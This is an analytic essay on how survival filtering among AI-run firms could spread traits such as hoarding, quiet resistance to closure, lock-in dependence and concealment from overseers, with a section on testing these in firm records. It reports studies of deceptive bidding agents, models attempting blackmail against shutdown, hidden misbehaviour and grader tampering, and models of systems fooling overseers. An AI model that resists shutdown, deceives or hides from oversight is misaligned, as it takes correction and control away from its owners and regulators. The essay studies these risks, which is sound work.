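A change that persists inside a firm does not necessarily help the firm survive. The lease might deter the charity from closing the firm, or it might bankrupt the firm. Profit can also be a misleading guide to survival, since it measures how well a change works under present conditions. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes "competency traps", in which organizations do badly after circumstances change because of skills they learned earlier.

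### Filtering between rules

A firm's rule for deciding which changes to keep can stay the same while nearly everything else about the firm changes. Filtering can then act on that rule, even if individual routines come and go too quickly for filtering to affect them.

Suppose there are 300 of these transport firms, with 100 following each rule. The firms that follow the charity's goal have a hazard of 0.20 a year, because they close readily when the hospital no longer needs them. The profit-following firms have a hazard of 0.10. If the unmanaged firms often go bankrupt under their leases, their hazard might be 0.30. After ten years, about 14 charity-following, 37 profit-following and 5 unmanaged firms remain, so two-thirds of the survivors follow profit. But if the unmanaged firms have steady grants, the leases may mostly deter closure, and their hazard might be only 0.05. Then about 61 unmanaged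 firms remain, or 55 percent of the survivors. Which rule does best depends on whether firms mostly close because they run out of money or because an owner closes them.

Levinthal and Posen instead simulated competition between firms with different rules for testing changes. Each firm made 20 yes-or-no choices, giving about a million combinations, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. A firm could try two changes in each of 100 periods. Some firms had to make a change to find out whether it helped, and reversed it in the next period if it didn't. Others could judge a change beforehand and adopted only the ones that helped. When no firms failed, both groups ended with the same average performance.

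Levinthal and Posen then let firms fail. Firms further behind the current leader were more likely to fail, and no new firms entered. When about 95 percent of firms failed, the ones that judged changes before making them went from half the population to 63 percent of the survivors, even though their method had no long-run advantage. The other firms performed badly while trying out changes that turned out to be mistakes, and their performance partway through predicted their final performance less well. In period 15, the correlation between the two was 0.36, compared with 0.52 for the firms that judged beforehand.

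Judging changes beforehand was not enough, however. A third group did this but worked on only half of its choices until period 30. These firms did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because starting on the second half disrupted much of what they had achieved in the first half. So firms that improve steadily fare better in the simulation, at least in the stable environment that Levinthal and Posen modeled.

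An AI-run firm that can test a change on a copy of its own software might have a similar advantage. But the simulation can't show what such a firm would get steadily better at, because its firms chose their changes using the same measure of performance that determined which of them failed. In the transport example, the charity's goal is very different from the causes of closure.

### Bidders that rewrote their instructions

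*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when competing agents revise themselves. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of its real costs and abilities. A third agent, acting as the client, chose between them using only what they said. A fourth agent, which could see the private descriptions, counted the false claims. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

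After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won and received the client's feedback. It then worked out what it could have done better and rewrote its own instructions. These are the results for the main bidder when its instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
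| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

All six models became more deceptive and won more often. No bidder went out of business or left descendants, so population selection played no part. Pilgrim and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast this study with their own market.

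Deception was already present before any bidder rewrote its instructions, with at least one falsehood in between 84 and 94 percent of sessions, although Ying and colleagues describe it as emerging spontaneously. The experiment also couldn't establish their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Each bidder revised its instructions only once, and there was no population for an alternative to invade. A single revision also doesn't show that changes accumulate.

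The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The "before" figures match those for a baseline in which each bidder spoke once. The client was supposed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the two sides' win rates should add up to 100 percent, but the reported rates for that baseline add up to 12 percent at most. When a session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen they are 88 and 52 percent. Ying and colleagues don't explain either discrepancy.

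They also compared different goals for the rewriting, using three of the models, ten scenarios and instructions that permitted deception. Some bidders got no further guidance, some were told to win without lying, and some were told to win at any cost. With no guidance, falsehoods appeared in as many as 82 percent of turns. Under the honesty goal, they appeared in about 40 percent, and Gemini still won every contract. This supports the idea that the same agent develops in different directions depending on which changes it tries to keep.

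But under the honesty goal, the Gemini and Kimi bidders made more false claims in fewer turns, averaging more than five a session compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as greater "rhetorical intensity", although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. An owner who checked only how many messages contained a lie would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

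Bidders in the arena also never had to deliver what they promised, such as a website in 14 days, though delivery matters in real markets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation. A firm that decided which changes to keep based on completed contracts or repeat business might have learned something different from the same losses.

### Complex traits without offspring

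A designer can give an organization a complex defense that filtering then makes common. Conclusion C doesn't cover this case, because it is about defenses that nobody designed. If organizations can redesign themselves, the designer may be one of the organization's own agents, who can add the defense long after it was founded.

C could also be true even if organizations have no offspring. An AI-run firm might add a second hosting company to avoid outages, build up a reserve to get cheaper credit, and sign long contracts to get lower prices. If each change raises profit, the firm keeps it. Eventually it might have all ten of the arrangements that make up the complex defense in the earlier example, having adopted each one deliberately but without any person or agent setting out to build a defense.

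Redesign also weakens the limit that the entry mix places on filtering. Suppose founders set up 200 organizations a year, all of them ordinary, and nobody copies the survivors. Ordinary organizations have a hazard of 0.20, as before, and redesign themselves to be self-perpetuating at a rate of 0.05 a year. The number of ordinary organizations settles at 200 / 0.25, or 800, and 40 of these become self-perpetuating each year. Self-perpetuating organizations have a hazard of 0.05, so their number levels off at 40 / 0.05, which is also 800. They end up as half the population even though founders set up none of them. If the population starts as 1,000 ordinary organizations, the self-perpetuating share is about 29 percent after ten years and 40 percent after twenty.

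The redesign rate of 0.05 is only an illustration. In general, the long-run ratio of self-perpetuating to ordinary organizations equals the rate at which ordinary organizations become self-perpetuating, divided by the rate at which self-perpetuating ones fail or turn back. If owners' reviews turn self-perpetuating organizations back into ordinary ones at a rate of 0.20 a year, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.05 / 0.25, or one in five, and their share of the population falls from half to about 17 percent. Reviews have this effect only while owners can still undo the changes.

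## Judging which dangerous traits filtering would favor

Owners can reverse a change only if they notice it, so the changes that nobody notices tend to last. Other dangerous traits are conspicuous, or expensive, and may disappear quickly. Whether filtering makes a danger more common therefore depends on the trait, and three questions help to decide:

- Does the trait lower the hazard, counting every way in which an organization can close?
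- Do some new organizations already have it?
- If none do, is it simple enough to turn up without accumulation?

Filtering makes a trait rarer if it makes organizations less likely to survive, no matter how many founders choose it. A trait that helps organizations survive can't spread until at least one of them has it. A simple trait, such as a charter without a dissolution clause, can arise by chance, but a complex one can't.

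None of the questions is about whether the trait is harmful. A reserve that helps a useful firm survive a recession can also keep an unwanted firm going for years.

### Who closes organizations, and why

An organization's hazard is the sum of separate risks. Suppose that a typical AI-run firm has a hazard of 0.20 a year, of which 0.12 comes from bankruptcy, 0.06 from owners dissolving the firm, and 0.02 from regulators closing it for violations. A charter that stops owners from dissolving the firm removes 0.06, as does a cash reserve that halves the risk of bankruptcy. Hiding violations removes 0.02 at most, so in this population it matters much less than either. If regulators became ten times as active, hiding violations would become the most valuable of the three protections.

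Filtering favors organizations that avoid whatever prompts people to close them, which may differ from what those people care about. A creditor responds to an unpaid bill, and a regulator responds to a violation that somebody has detected. Boudry and Friederich argue that people can direct selection, but people can do so only to the extent that they can see the trait they want to remove.

The table gives a judgment on six traits, assuming that nobody copies the survivors.

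| Trait | Does it lower the hazard? | Do newcomers have it? | Is it simple? | Likely result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding reserves | Yes, unless it attracts a takeover | Yes | Yes | More common |
| Resisting closure | Yes, if owners or overseers do much of the closing and the resistance doesn't provoke them | Yes, in simple forms | A restrictive charter is; a ten-part defense isn't | Simple, quiet forms more common |
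| Making others dependent | Usually | Yes | Yes | More common |
| Political entrenchment | Only if the protection is private | Rarely, since influence takes time and money | Lobbying is; lasting influence usually isn't | Little effect at first |
| Concealment from overseers | Compared with open offending, yes; compared with harmless conduct, only if detection is poor | Probably in some | Hiding a record is; defeating a thorough audit isn't | More common among offenders, perhaps rarer overall |
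| Independence from human maintenance | Only if self-repair is worth its cost | Partly, as backups and spare hosting | Partial forms are; full independence isn't | Partial forms slightly more common |

### Hoarding reserves

To defend the assumption that firms maximize profit, economists have often argued that competition eliminates those that don't. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model in which the opposite happens, but they did not test it on data from real firms.

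In the model, a firm's earnings vary at random. The manager adds them to the firm's capital and decides how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Profit here means the expected total of future payouts, with later ones discounted. A manager who maximizes it lets capital build up to a set level and pays out everything above that, because investors would then rather receive the next dollar than keep it in the firm for extra safety. Capital never exceeds this level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is certain to fail and that its expected life is finite.

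A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average can keep building up capital instead. If it earns m a year on average, with a variance of v, pays out w a year and starts with capital y, then

chance of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / v)

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and investors discount future payouts at 5 percent a year. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, the profit-maximizing reserve is about $8.4 million, and a firm that starts with that reserve has an expected life of about 121 years. If the firm starts with the same reserve but pays out only $500,000 a year, it has an 88 percent chance of never failing.

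The certainty of failure therefore matters little over a few decades unless investors are impatient. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the best reserve drops to $3.6 million and the expected life to six and a half years.

In the model, investors will fund even a firm that keeps so much of its money, as long as it is productive enough to pay them the market return and still have some left over. Competition for funds would force every funded firm to maximize profit only if it pushed the market return up to the most that any firm could offer.

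Dutta and Radner also let an identical group of new firms enter every period, which is replenished filtering. The profit maximizers' share of all firms then goes to zero, just as ordinary organizations' share fell in the earlier case where others had a hazard of zero.

Dutta and Radner expect the threat of takeover by outsiders to restrain firms from hoarding too much cash, but not necessarily to stop them. They also find that their conclusion fails if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never fund a firm that held back cash. Human firms are nowhere near that condition, but AI-run firms could come closer because their software is easy to copy, and easier copying would work against hoarding.

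The number of survivors can also be a misleading measure of their importance. Dutta and Radner describe a related model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that put survival first come to dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### Resisting closure

A founder can make survival part of a company's legal purpose. Denmark's industrial foundations, for example, are independent nonprofits that own businesses, and their charters oblige them to keep those businesses going. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in the country, about 400 of which own companies, such as Maersk and Novo Nordisk.

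Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, asked whether foundation ownership makes companies behave differently. The working-paper version, which uses Danish data, reports that foundation ownership is very stable compared with other kinds, and that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, carry less debt and have higher survival rates.

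This evidence comes from real companies, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the charters. If founders mostly give foundations companies that are already sound, those companies would tend to last under any owner. Low debt would also help a company survive whatever its charter says.

These companies also show that an organization can resist closure without harming its customers. A foundation can refuse to sell or dissolve a company, but the company still needs people to buy its products. An organization is more dangerous if it can resist closure and also doesn't need willing customers, for example because an endowment funds it.

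In an AI-run organization, resistance to closure could also come from the agents. Arbel and colleagues cite research Anthropic published in 2025 in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. So some new organizations could run on agents that resist closure even if no founder asked for it. This doesn't show how many would, because a model's behavior under conditions that bring out resistance is a poor guide to how often it resists in ordinary use.

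Blackmail would not necessarily help an organization last, because an owner who receives a threat has a new reason to close the organization and to warn others about the model behind it. If most threats fail, filtering removes the agents that make them. An agent that signs a ten-year lease with a heavy exit penalty causes less alarm and may be harder to stop. The owner may also be able to replace the agent and keep the organization, or close the organization and find the same agent at work elsewhere, so a resistant agent and a resistant organization do not always survive together.

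### Making others dependent

In *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker distinguish an organization's performance from its persistence, and argue that many organizations persist despite performing badly. Economists had long held instead that efficient organizations keep replacing inefficient ones.

An organization that performs poorly can survive partly because the people who would lose most from its closure are often not its owners. A factory that loses money may stay open because its workers, its suppliers and the town around it all press for that, and together they may care more than the owners do. The factory stays open because so many people depend on it, and its poor performance does nothing to help it survive.

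An AI-run firm would have few or no employees to defend it, so it would need others who depend on it. Suppose one such firm runs the payroll for 500 employers and keeps their records in a format no competitor can read. Moving to the best competitor would cost each employer $20,000 and save it $4,000 a year. The move would take five years to pay for itself, so many employers would stay with a service they would not choose today. To close the firm, a regulator would also have to find another way to pay the employers' staff at the end of the month.

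Dependence therefore lowers the risk from both customers and overseers. It is also simple, and many ordinary companies already aim for it, so filtering can favor it from the start. Hendrycks's example of an AI that is a nuisance to deactivate illustrates this trait.

Customers' dependence on an organization protects it less well against bankruptcy. Customers who can't easily leave may still pay too little to cover its costs. They might rescue it, or they might jointly pay for a replacement that none of them could have afforded alone.

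### Political entrenchment

Political influence can help an organization avoid closure, but filtering may do little to spread it. Suppose some AI-run firms pay for a campaign that wins a law making all AI-run firms harder to close. The law lowers every firm's hazard from 0.20 to 0.15, but the firms that paid for the campaign have less cash left, which raises theirs to 0.16. They now fail slightly faster than the firms that paid nothing, so political activity becomes rarer among the survivors, even though it has made the whole population more durable.

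Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make the equivalent point about AI systems that help people. If the help makes people better able to support all AI systems, competitors that gave no help benefit just as much. Selection favors helping only if people direct their support toward the systems that helped.

A private protection, such as an exclusive license, an exemption or a long government contract, lowers the hazard of the firm that obtained it but not those of its competitors. Filtering can therefore make such protections more common among survivors. But few new firms have them, because officials usually deal with organizations that already have money and a track record. A firm is more likely to acquire political protection by redesigning itself after it has lasted for some time.

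The two dangers call for different evidence. To learn whether filtering is spreading entrenchment, a researcher would compare the failure rates of firms with and without private protections. That comparison would not reveal the effect of a law that protects every firm.

### Concealment from overseers

Suppose that 1,000 AI-run firms handle customers' medical records. Of these, 800 are harmless, 100 sell the records secretly and 100 sell them openly. Regulators close the open offenders quickly. With the hazards below and no newcomers, these are the expected numbers after five years:

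| Kind of firm | Hazard per year | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.20 | 800 | 294 |
| Concealed offenders | 0.30 | 100 | 22 |
| Open offenders | 0.80 | 100 | 2 |

Open offenders' hazard is 0.50 a year higher than concealed offenders', so over five years concealed offenders become exp(2.5), or about twelve, times more common relative to open ones. Someone who studied only offenders would see the concealed share rise from half to 92 percent. Yet concealed offenders become about 40 percent less common relative to harmless firms, because their hazard is 0.10 a year higher.

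The regulators have done some good, but less than they may think. The true share of offending firms falls from 20 percent to 7.6 percent, but if regulators count only open offenders, it appears to fall from 10 percent to 0.6 percent.

If founders keep starting firms of all three kinds, the shift among offenders is also much smaller. With equal numbers of new concealed and open offenders each year, there would eventually be about 2.7 concealed offenders for each open one, which is the ratio of their average lifespans (3.3 years and 1.25 years).

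Concealed offenders could also gain on harmless firms if the offense pays well enough. Suppose income from selling records cuts the annual risk of bankruptcy from 0.20 to 0.10. Regulators then contribute 0.70 a year to the open offenders' hazard and 0.20 to the concealed offenders'. If regulators caught concealed offenders at a rate below 0.10 a year, those firms would outlast the harmless ones. Regulators could counter this by finding more concealed offenders, but not by closing open ones faster.

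The example assumes that regulators never punish a harmless firm by mistake. Lo and Zhao show why mistakes matter, using a model in which overseers reduce the replication of any AI system they judge to be serving itself at people's expense. The model has four types of system. A compliant system gives up 10 percent of its growth to help people. A "display" system helps nobody but gives up 15 percent to look compliant, and an "escape" system gives up 20 percent to replicate where overseers can't reach it. The fourth type makes no effort to avoid the penalty. Overseers misjudge one system in ten, except for display systems, which always fool them.

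With these numbers, compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty cuts a system's replication by about 12 to 56 percent. If the penalty is weaker, systems that ignore the overseers grow fastest. Display systems grow fastest when the penalty is stronger, because overseers sometimes misjudge compliant systems and penalize them. At a penalty of 90 percent, compliant systems keep 81.9 percent of their possible growth and display systems keep 85 percent.

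More accurate oversight could help, as could milder penalties. By Lo and Zhao's formula, display would not beat compliance even at the maximum penalty if overseers misjudged fewer than about 5.6 percent of systems. This part of the model goes beyond filtering because it concerns how fast systems multiply. Mistaken closures would have the same kind of effect, though, because a harmless firm that regulators often close by mistake can have a higher hazard than an offender that pays to look harmless.

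Some evidence already suggests that AI systems hide things from their evaluators. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 work in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases make it plausible that some new AI-run organizations would conceal offenses without any founder planning it. They provide less evidence about whether the concealment would survive if auditors traced payments or interviewed customers.

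### Independence from human maintenance

AI-run organizations depend on people to repair machines, supply electricity and restore service after a breakdown. This gives people some influence, because they can choose which organizations to help. Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favor systems that stop depending on people.

Their model follows lineages of AI systems, meaning groups that share software and pass on the same policy. In each cycle of training and deployment, there is some chance of a breakdown that hits a whole lineage at once. A lineage can protect itself in two ways. It can spend resources on a service to people, who are then more likely to restore it, or it can spend them on its own capacity to recover. "Aligned" refers only to performing the service, whatever goals the system may have. Selection favors self-reliance over alignment if

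ζ > r × h / c

Here ζ is the recovery capacity that a lineage gets from each unit of resources it invests in itself. The system uses a share c of its resources to perform the service. People provide an amount of recovery h to a system they decide to restore. How well they target their help is measured by r, the probability that they restore an aligned system minus the probability that they restore one that serves only itself. Performing the service therefore brings r × h of extra recovery for a share c of resources, and the condition compares this recovery per unit of resources with that from self-repair.

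In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restore 95 percent of aligned systems and 5 percent of the others, so r is 0.9. The chance of a breakdown is 5 percent per cycle, and with h at 1 and c at 0.10, the threshold is 9. When ζ is just below 9, the favored lineage performs the service about 45 percent of the time, which uses about 4.5 percent of its resources. A small improvement in technology can raise ζ just above 9, and selection then favors a lineage that puts the same 4.5 percent into self-repair and never performs the service.

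Careless targeting lowers the threshold of ζ above which filtering favors self-reliance. If people restored 75 percent of aligned systems and 25 percent of the others, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 5.

The condition assumes that breakdowns are no more likely per cycle than the share c, and that people give no rewards between breakdowns. Such rewards could change the outcome. In a version of the model without investment in self-repair, Lo and Zhao find that selection favors full alignment if targeted rewards cover its cost. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities are hard to estimate.

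They also simulated the competition between alignment and self-repair. The simulation began with 10,201 types in equal numbers, one for each combination of 101 levels of alignment and 101 levels of investment in self-repair. It ran for 100,000 cycles, with 4,930 breakdowns. Each type multiplied or shrank at its own fixed rates, no new types appeared, and chance affected only the timing of the breakdowns.

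The simulation copies types exactly, so it only selects among those present at the start, as in the earlier case where founders copied random survivors. It can't show how self-repair would first arise in a lineage, because the starting list already included self-repairing lineages. Lo and Zhao describe the same limit in their model of what happens after human control ends, where selection cannot produce the best type if that type is absent.

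The simulation also covers at least 25,000 years, since it runs for 100,000 cycles and Lo and Zhao take each cycle to last between three months and a year. In other simulations, the population typically needed 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the favored level of alignment, which is still at least 150 years.

Filtering among organizations could be just as slow. Suppose 5 percent of AI-run organizations suffer a serious breakdown each year, and 80 percent of those that depend on people recover, compared with 95 percent of those that can repair themselves. Breakdowns then add 0.01 to the yearly hazard of the dependent organizations and 0.0025 to that of the self-repairing ones. With a gap of 0.0075, the odds that a surviving organization is self-repairing take about 92 years to double. If paying for self-repair raised the risk of bankruptcy by even 0.01 a year, filtering would favor the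 dependent organizations.

Automatic backups and a second hosting company cost little, and many founders would choose them anyway. To operate without people, an organization would also need its own electricity, a supply of replacement chips and machines to install them. Full independence is therefore a complex trait, and filtering could spread it only after a designer or cumulative selection had produced it.

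## Telling the processes apart in records of real firms

The judgments on these six traits come from reasoning about hazards, and records of real organizations could prove them wrong. Good records could also show why a trait became more common. A researcher would need to find out how much of the change came from organizations closing, how much from organizations changing themselves, and whether new organizations took the trait from particular predecessors.

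### Following one founding cohort

It is simplest to start with a cohort, all the organizations founded in one year, because later arrivals can't affect the result. Suppose 100 AI-run firms start with an average reserve of 6 months, and five years later the 60 that are left average 9 months. The researcher then looks up the starting reserves of those 60. If they averaged 7 months, closures account for one month of the rise and changes within the survivors account for the other two. This split is the Price equation applied to a cohort.

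Forty random closures would also have moved the average a little. To see how much, the researcher can remove 40 of the 100 firms at random, average the starting reserves of the other 60, and repeat this thousands of times. If starting reserves have a standard deviation of 3 months, these averages will have a standard deviation of about a quarter of a month, so a one-month rise is very unlikely to be luck. With ten firms and four closures, the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.8 months, and a one-month rise could easily be luck. The random closures serve the same purpose as the neutral condition in the experiment with language-model agents.

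Even if luck is ruled out, something other than reserves may have kept the firms open. Rich founders might provide both large reserves and useful connections, so it helps to compare firms whose founders had similar wealth.

Measuring only at the start and the end can also mislead. Suppose every firm starts with 6 months of reserves. Half gain a month, the other half lose one, and all the firms that lost a month close. The survivors started at 6 and now hold 7, so the whole rise counts as change within survivors in the calculation. But the average change across all firms was zero, and the average rose only because the firms that lost a month closed. Yearly measurements, including one shortly before each closure, would show those losses.

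### Comparing newcomers with their sources

A single cohort can't show inheritance. To test for it, a researcher has to know which organization each newcomer came from, whether through copied files, a parent company or founders who used to work there. The researcher then compares the newcomer with its source, as the source was when the newcomer started, and with an unrelated organization. If newcomers' reserves differ from their sources' by one month on average and from unrelated firms' by three, inheritance is a plausible explanation.

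A fair comparison would use an unrelated organization with the same software vendor, lender, industry and founding year as the newcomer, since these can make firms alike without any copying. If the newcomer resembles that organization as closely as it resembles its suspected source, the evidence points to replenished filtering.

Knudsen stresses the difference between the properties that selection acts on and those that organizations transmit. Selection may act on an AI-run firm's cash while founders copy its instructions, so the researcher should compare both.

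### What productivity studies measure

Economists have broken down changes in productivity (output relative to inputs) in a similar way. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used US census records of manufacturing plants, not firms, so a closure in their data may mean that a healthy company shut one factory. An industry's productivity is the average across its plants, weighted by each plant's share of output or labor.

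A made-up industry shows how the calculation works. Plant A's share falls from 50 to 40 percent while its productivity rises from 10 to 11. Plant B's share rises from 30 to 40 percent and its productivity from 12 to 13. Plant C, with a 20 percent share and a productivity of 7, closes. Plant D opens with a 20 percent share and a productivity of 12. The industry average rises from 10 to 12, and the calculation divides those 2 points into five parts:

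| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Within plants | Old share × change in productivity, for A and B | 0.8 |
| Between plants | Change in share × (old productivity − old industry average), for A and B | 0.2 |
| Cross | Change in share × change in productivity, for A and B | 0 |
| Entry | New share × (productivity − old industry average), for D | 0.4 |
| Exit | Old share × (old industry average − productivity), for C | 0.6 |

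The cross part is positive when the plants that improve most also tend to grow. It is zero here because A and B improved equally and A shrank by as much as B grew. Entry and exit together, known as net entry, account for half of the rise.

Foster and colleagues calculated the percentages below for the average American manufacturing industry between 1977 and 1987. They used two measures of productivity. The first, multifactor productivity, compares output with labor, capital and materials combined, and they weighted it by output. The second is output per hour, which they weighted by hours worked. They did the calculation twice for each measure, first with plants' starting shares, as in the example, and then with the average of starting and final shares, which removes the cross part.

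| Measure | Shares used | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity | Starting | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor productivity | Average | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour | Starting | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour | Average | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

Net entry contributes between 25 and 30 percent in every row, but the within-plant part ranges from 48 to 77 percent. Measurement error is one possible reason for that range. If a plant overstates its hours in 1977, its starting share of hours looks too large and its productivity later seems to rise more than it did. The calculation with starting shares then gives too much weight to an exaggerated improvement. If the plant overstates its output instead, and output sets the weights, the calculation gives too much weight to an improvement that looks too small. Averaging the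 shares reduces both errors.

Averaging can also hide a real pattern. Many American steel plants cut their workforces in this period and became much more productive. When the calculation uses starting shares, changes within plants account for 93 percent of the industry's growth in output per hour, and the cross part is −23 percent because plants were improving while they shrank.

The results also depend on the period studied. When plants are weighted by their starting shares, the within-plant part of multifactor productivity growth was negative for 1977 to 1982, which ended in a severe slump, and about half of the total for 1982 to 1987. The length of the period especially affects net entry, because new plants account for only about 1 percent of American manufacturing employment over one year but 26 percent over ten. In the studies of several countries that Foster and colleagues review, the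 within-plant part ranges from 23 to 100 percent of multifactor productivity growth.

More recent methods have not removed the disagreement. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared approaches that differ in whether they estimate the effect of inputs on output or on revenue. The two can give different results because a plant that raises its prices can earn more revenue without producing more. Under every approach, reallocation, the movement of activity from some producers to others, contributed significantly to productivity growth, but the size of the contribution varied.

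### Entry without inheritance

If plants opened and closed at random, net entry's share of productivity growth would reflect only those plants' share of the industry. Plants that closed between 1977 and 1987 made 22 percent of output in 1977, and plants that opened in that period made 21 percent in 1987. Net entry accounted for 25 percent of multifactor productivity growth over the period, only slightly more than those shares. The excess was much larger between 1987 and 1992, when net entry accounted for about a third of growth, although closing plants had made only 13 percent of output and new ones made 12 percent.

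An excess like this is evidence that new plants were better than the ones they replaced, but it doesn't show where their designs came from. Suppose a supplier sells a new machine that fits only newly built plants. Every entrant could then outperform every existing plant, and net entry could account for all of the industry's growth, without any entrant copying another plant. If entrants instead exactly copied typical survivors, inheritance would be perfect, but the entry part might be small because the newcomers would be no better than the plants already there. The census data cover things like shipments, employment and energy costs, but not the source of a plant's design, so we can't use them to tell these cases apart.

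Records of real firms can still show what happened within a cohort. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan followed the plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would close within ten years produced about 17 percent less per hour than established plants that stayed open, and those that would survive produced about 6 percent less. By 1987 the survivors' gap had narrowed to about 2 percent. If the two groups had worked equal hours in 1977, closures would account for about 6 points of the cohort's catching up, and the survivors' own improvement for about 4.

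The result is less clear for multifactor productivity. The survivors' later improvement was statistically significant, but the difference in 1977 between them and the plants that would close was not.

### Falling failure rates

Older firms can fail less often than young ones because firms learn, or because fragile firms fail early and leave a larger share of durable ones, as with Vaupel and Yashin's released prisoners. Suppose half of all new firms are durable, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, half are fragile, with a hazard of 0.20, and neither hazard changes as firms age. After ten years, durable firms make up 82 percent of the survivors, and the average hazard has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.077.

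Researchers can separate learning from a changing mix of firms if something unrelated to the firms' quality delays or hastens some of the exits. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) applies this idea to unemployment by comparing workers who had different amounts of notice before losing their jobs. Workers with longer notice were more likely to leave unemployment early. Those still unemployed later left more slowly than the remaining workers with shorter notice, which suggests that the people who could find work most easily had already gone. The observed rate of leaving unemployment fell by 43.6 percent over five months, but the paper estimates that an individual's chance fell by only 33.6 percent, and that the changing mix of workers accounts for the difference.

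A lottery for start-up grants could provide a similar test for firms. Suppose the population is half durable and half fragile, as before, and a grant prevents a firm from closing for three years. When the grants end, the funded firms have an average hazard of 12.5 percent, while the surviving unfunded firms of the same age average 10.8 percent because many of the fragile ones have already closed. If all the firms had been alike and had become safer with age, the two groups would have the same hazard.

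### How long companies last

The largest companies' records don't show the steep decline that such a mixture would produce. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard, with half of a cohort disappearing in about 10 years. This half-life is about 7 years if the estimate includes only companies that disappeared during the study, which leaves out the longest-lived. It is almost 12 years under one of the methods that also include companies that survived past the end of the study.

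A constant average hazard gives no sign of learning, but it doesn't prove that companies are alike. Filtering could lower the average while each company's own hazard rises with age. Daepp and colleagues also count a company's life from its first sales report in their database, not from its founding, so many weak companies may have failed before the count began.

"Death" has an unusually broad meaning in this study too. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of the deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for 8 percent. A takeover can end a profitable company and leave its routines running inside another, so a researcher studying self-perpetuating organizations would have to treat takeovers separately.

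Some differences between companies do show up at long lifespans. Daepp and colleagues note that more companies may reach extreme ages than a constant hazard implies. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would last a century and probably none would last two centuries, yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years.

A constant closure rate can also fit the average lifespan well but miss changes in the rate during a firm's early years. *Left-truncated discrete lifespans* (2024) assumes a constant closure rate for German enterprises and estimates an average life of 9.9 years. At that rate, 19 percent should close within two years and 41 percent within five. An earlier study of 1,621 German enterprises, which the paper cites for comparison, found 25 and 37 percent. The paper describes the two sets of figures as quite close, but those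 from the earlier study imply that about 13 percent of firms closed per year in the first two years and only about 6 percent per year in the next three. Learning or filtering could have caused that drop.

Accumulated luck could also make the hazard of closure fall with age. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026), a preprint, models the cash of a barely profitable business as a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down. A business site closes when its cash runs out. The share of sites still open falls in proportion to one over the square root of their age, which gives a hazard of 5 percent a year at age ten and 2.5 percent at age twenty. According to the preprint, American data on business sites by age fit this pattern. In the model, older sites are safer only because they happen to have built up more cash, so they need not have learned anything or started out more durable.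 To test this explanation, a researcher could compare young and old firms that hold the same amount of cash.

### Long survival and luck

The same problem arises with individual firms, because a firm that has survived very long may have been lucky rather than skilled. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of either 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck. The process is replenished filtering, since the worst-performing 10 percent leave in every period and new firms, each with an even chance of being skilled, take their places.

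In one version, each firm draws its luck at founding and keeps it for life. If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the share rises at first but then falls back toward 50 percent, so firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

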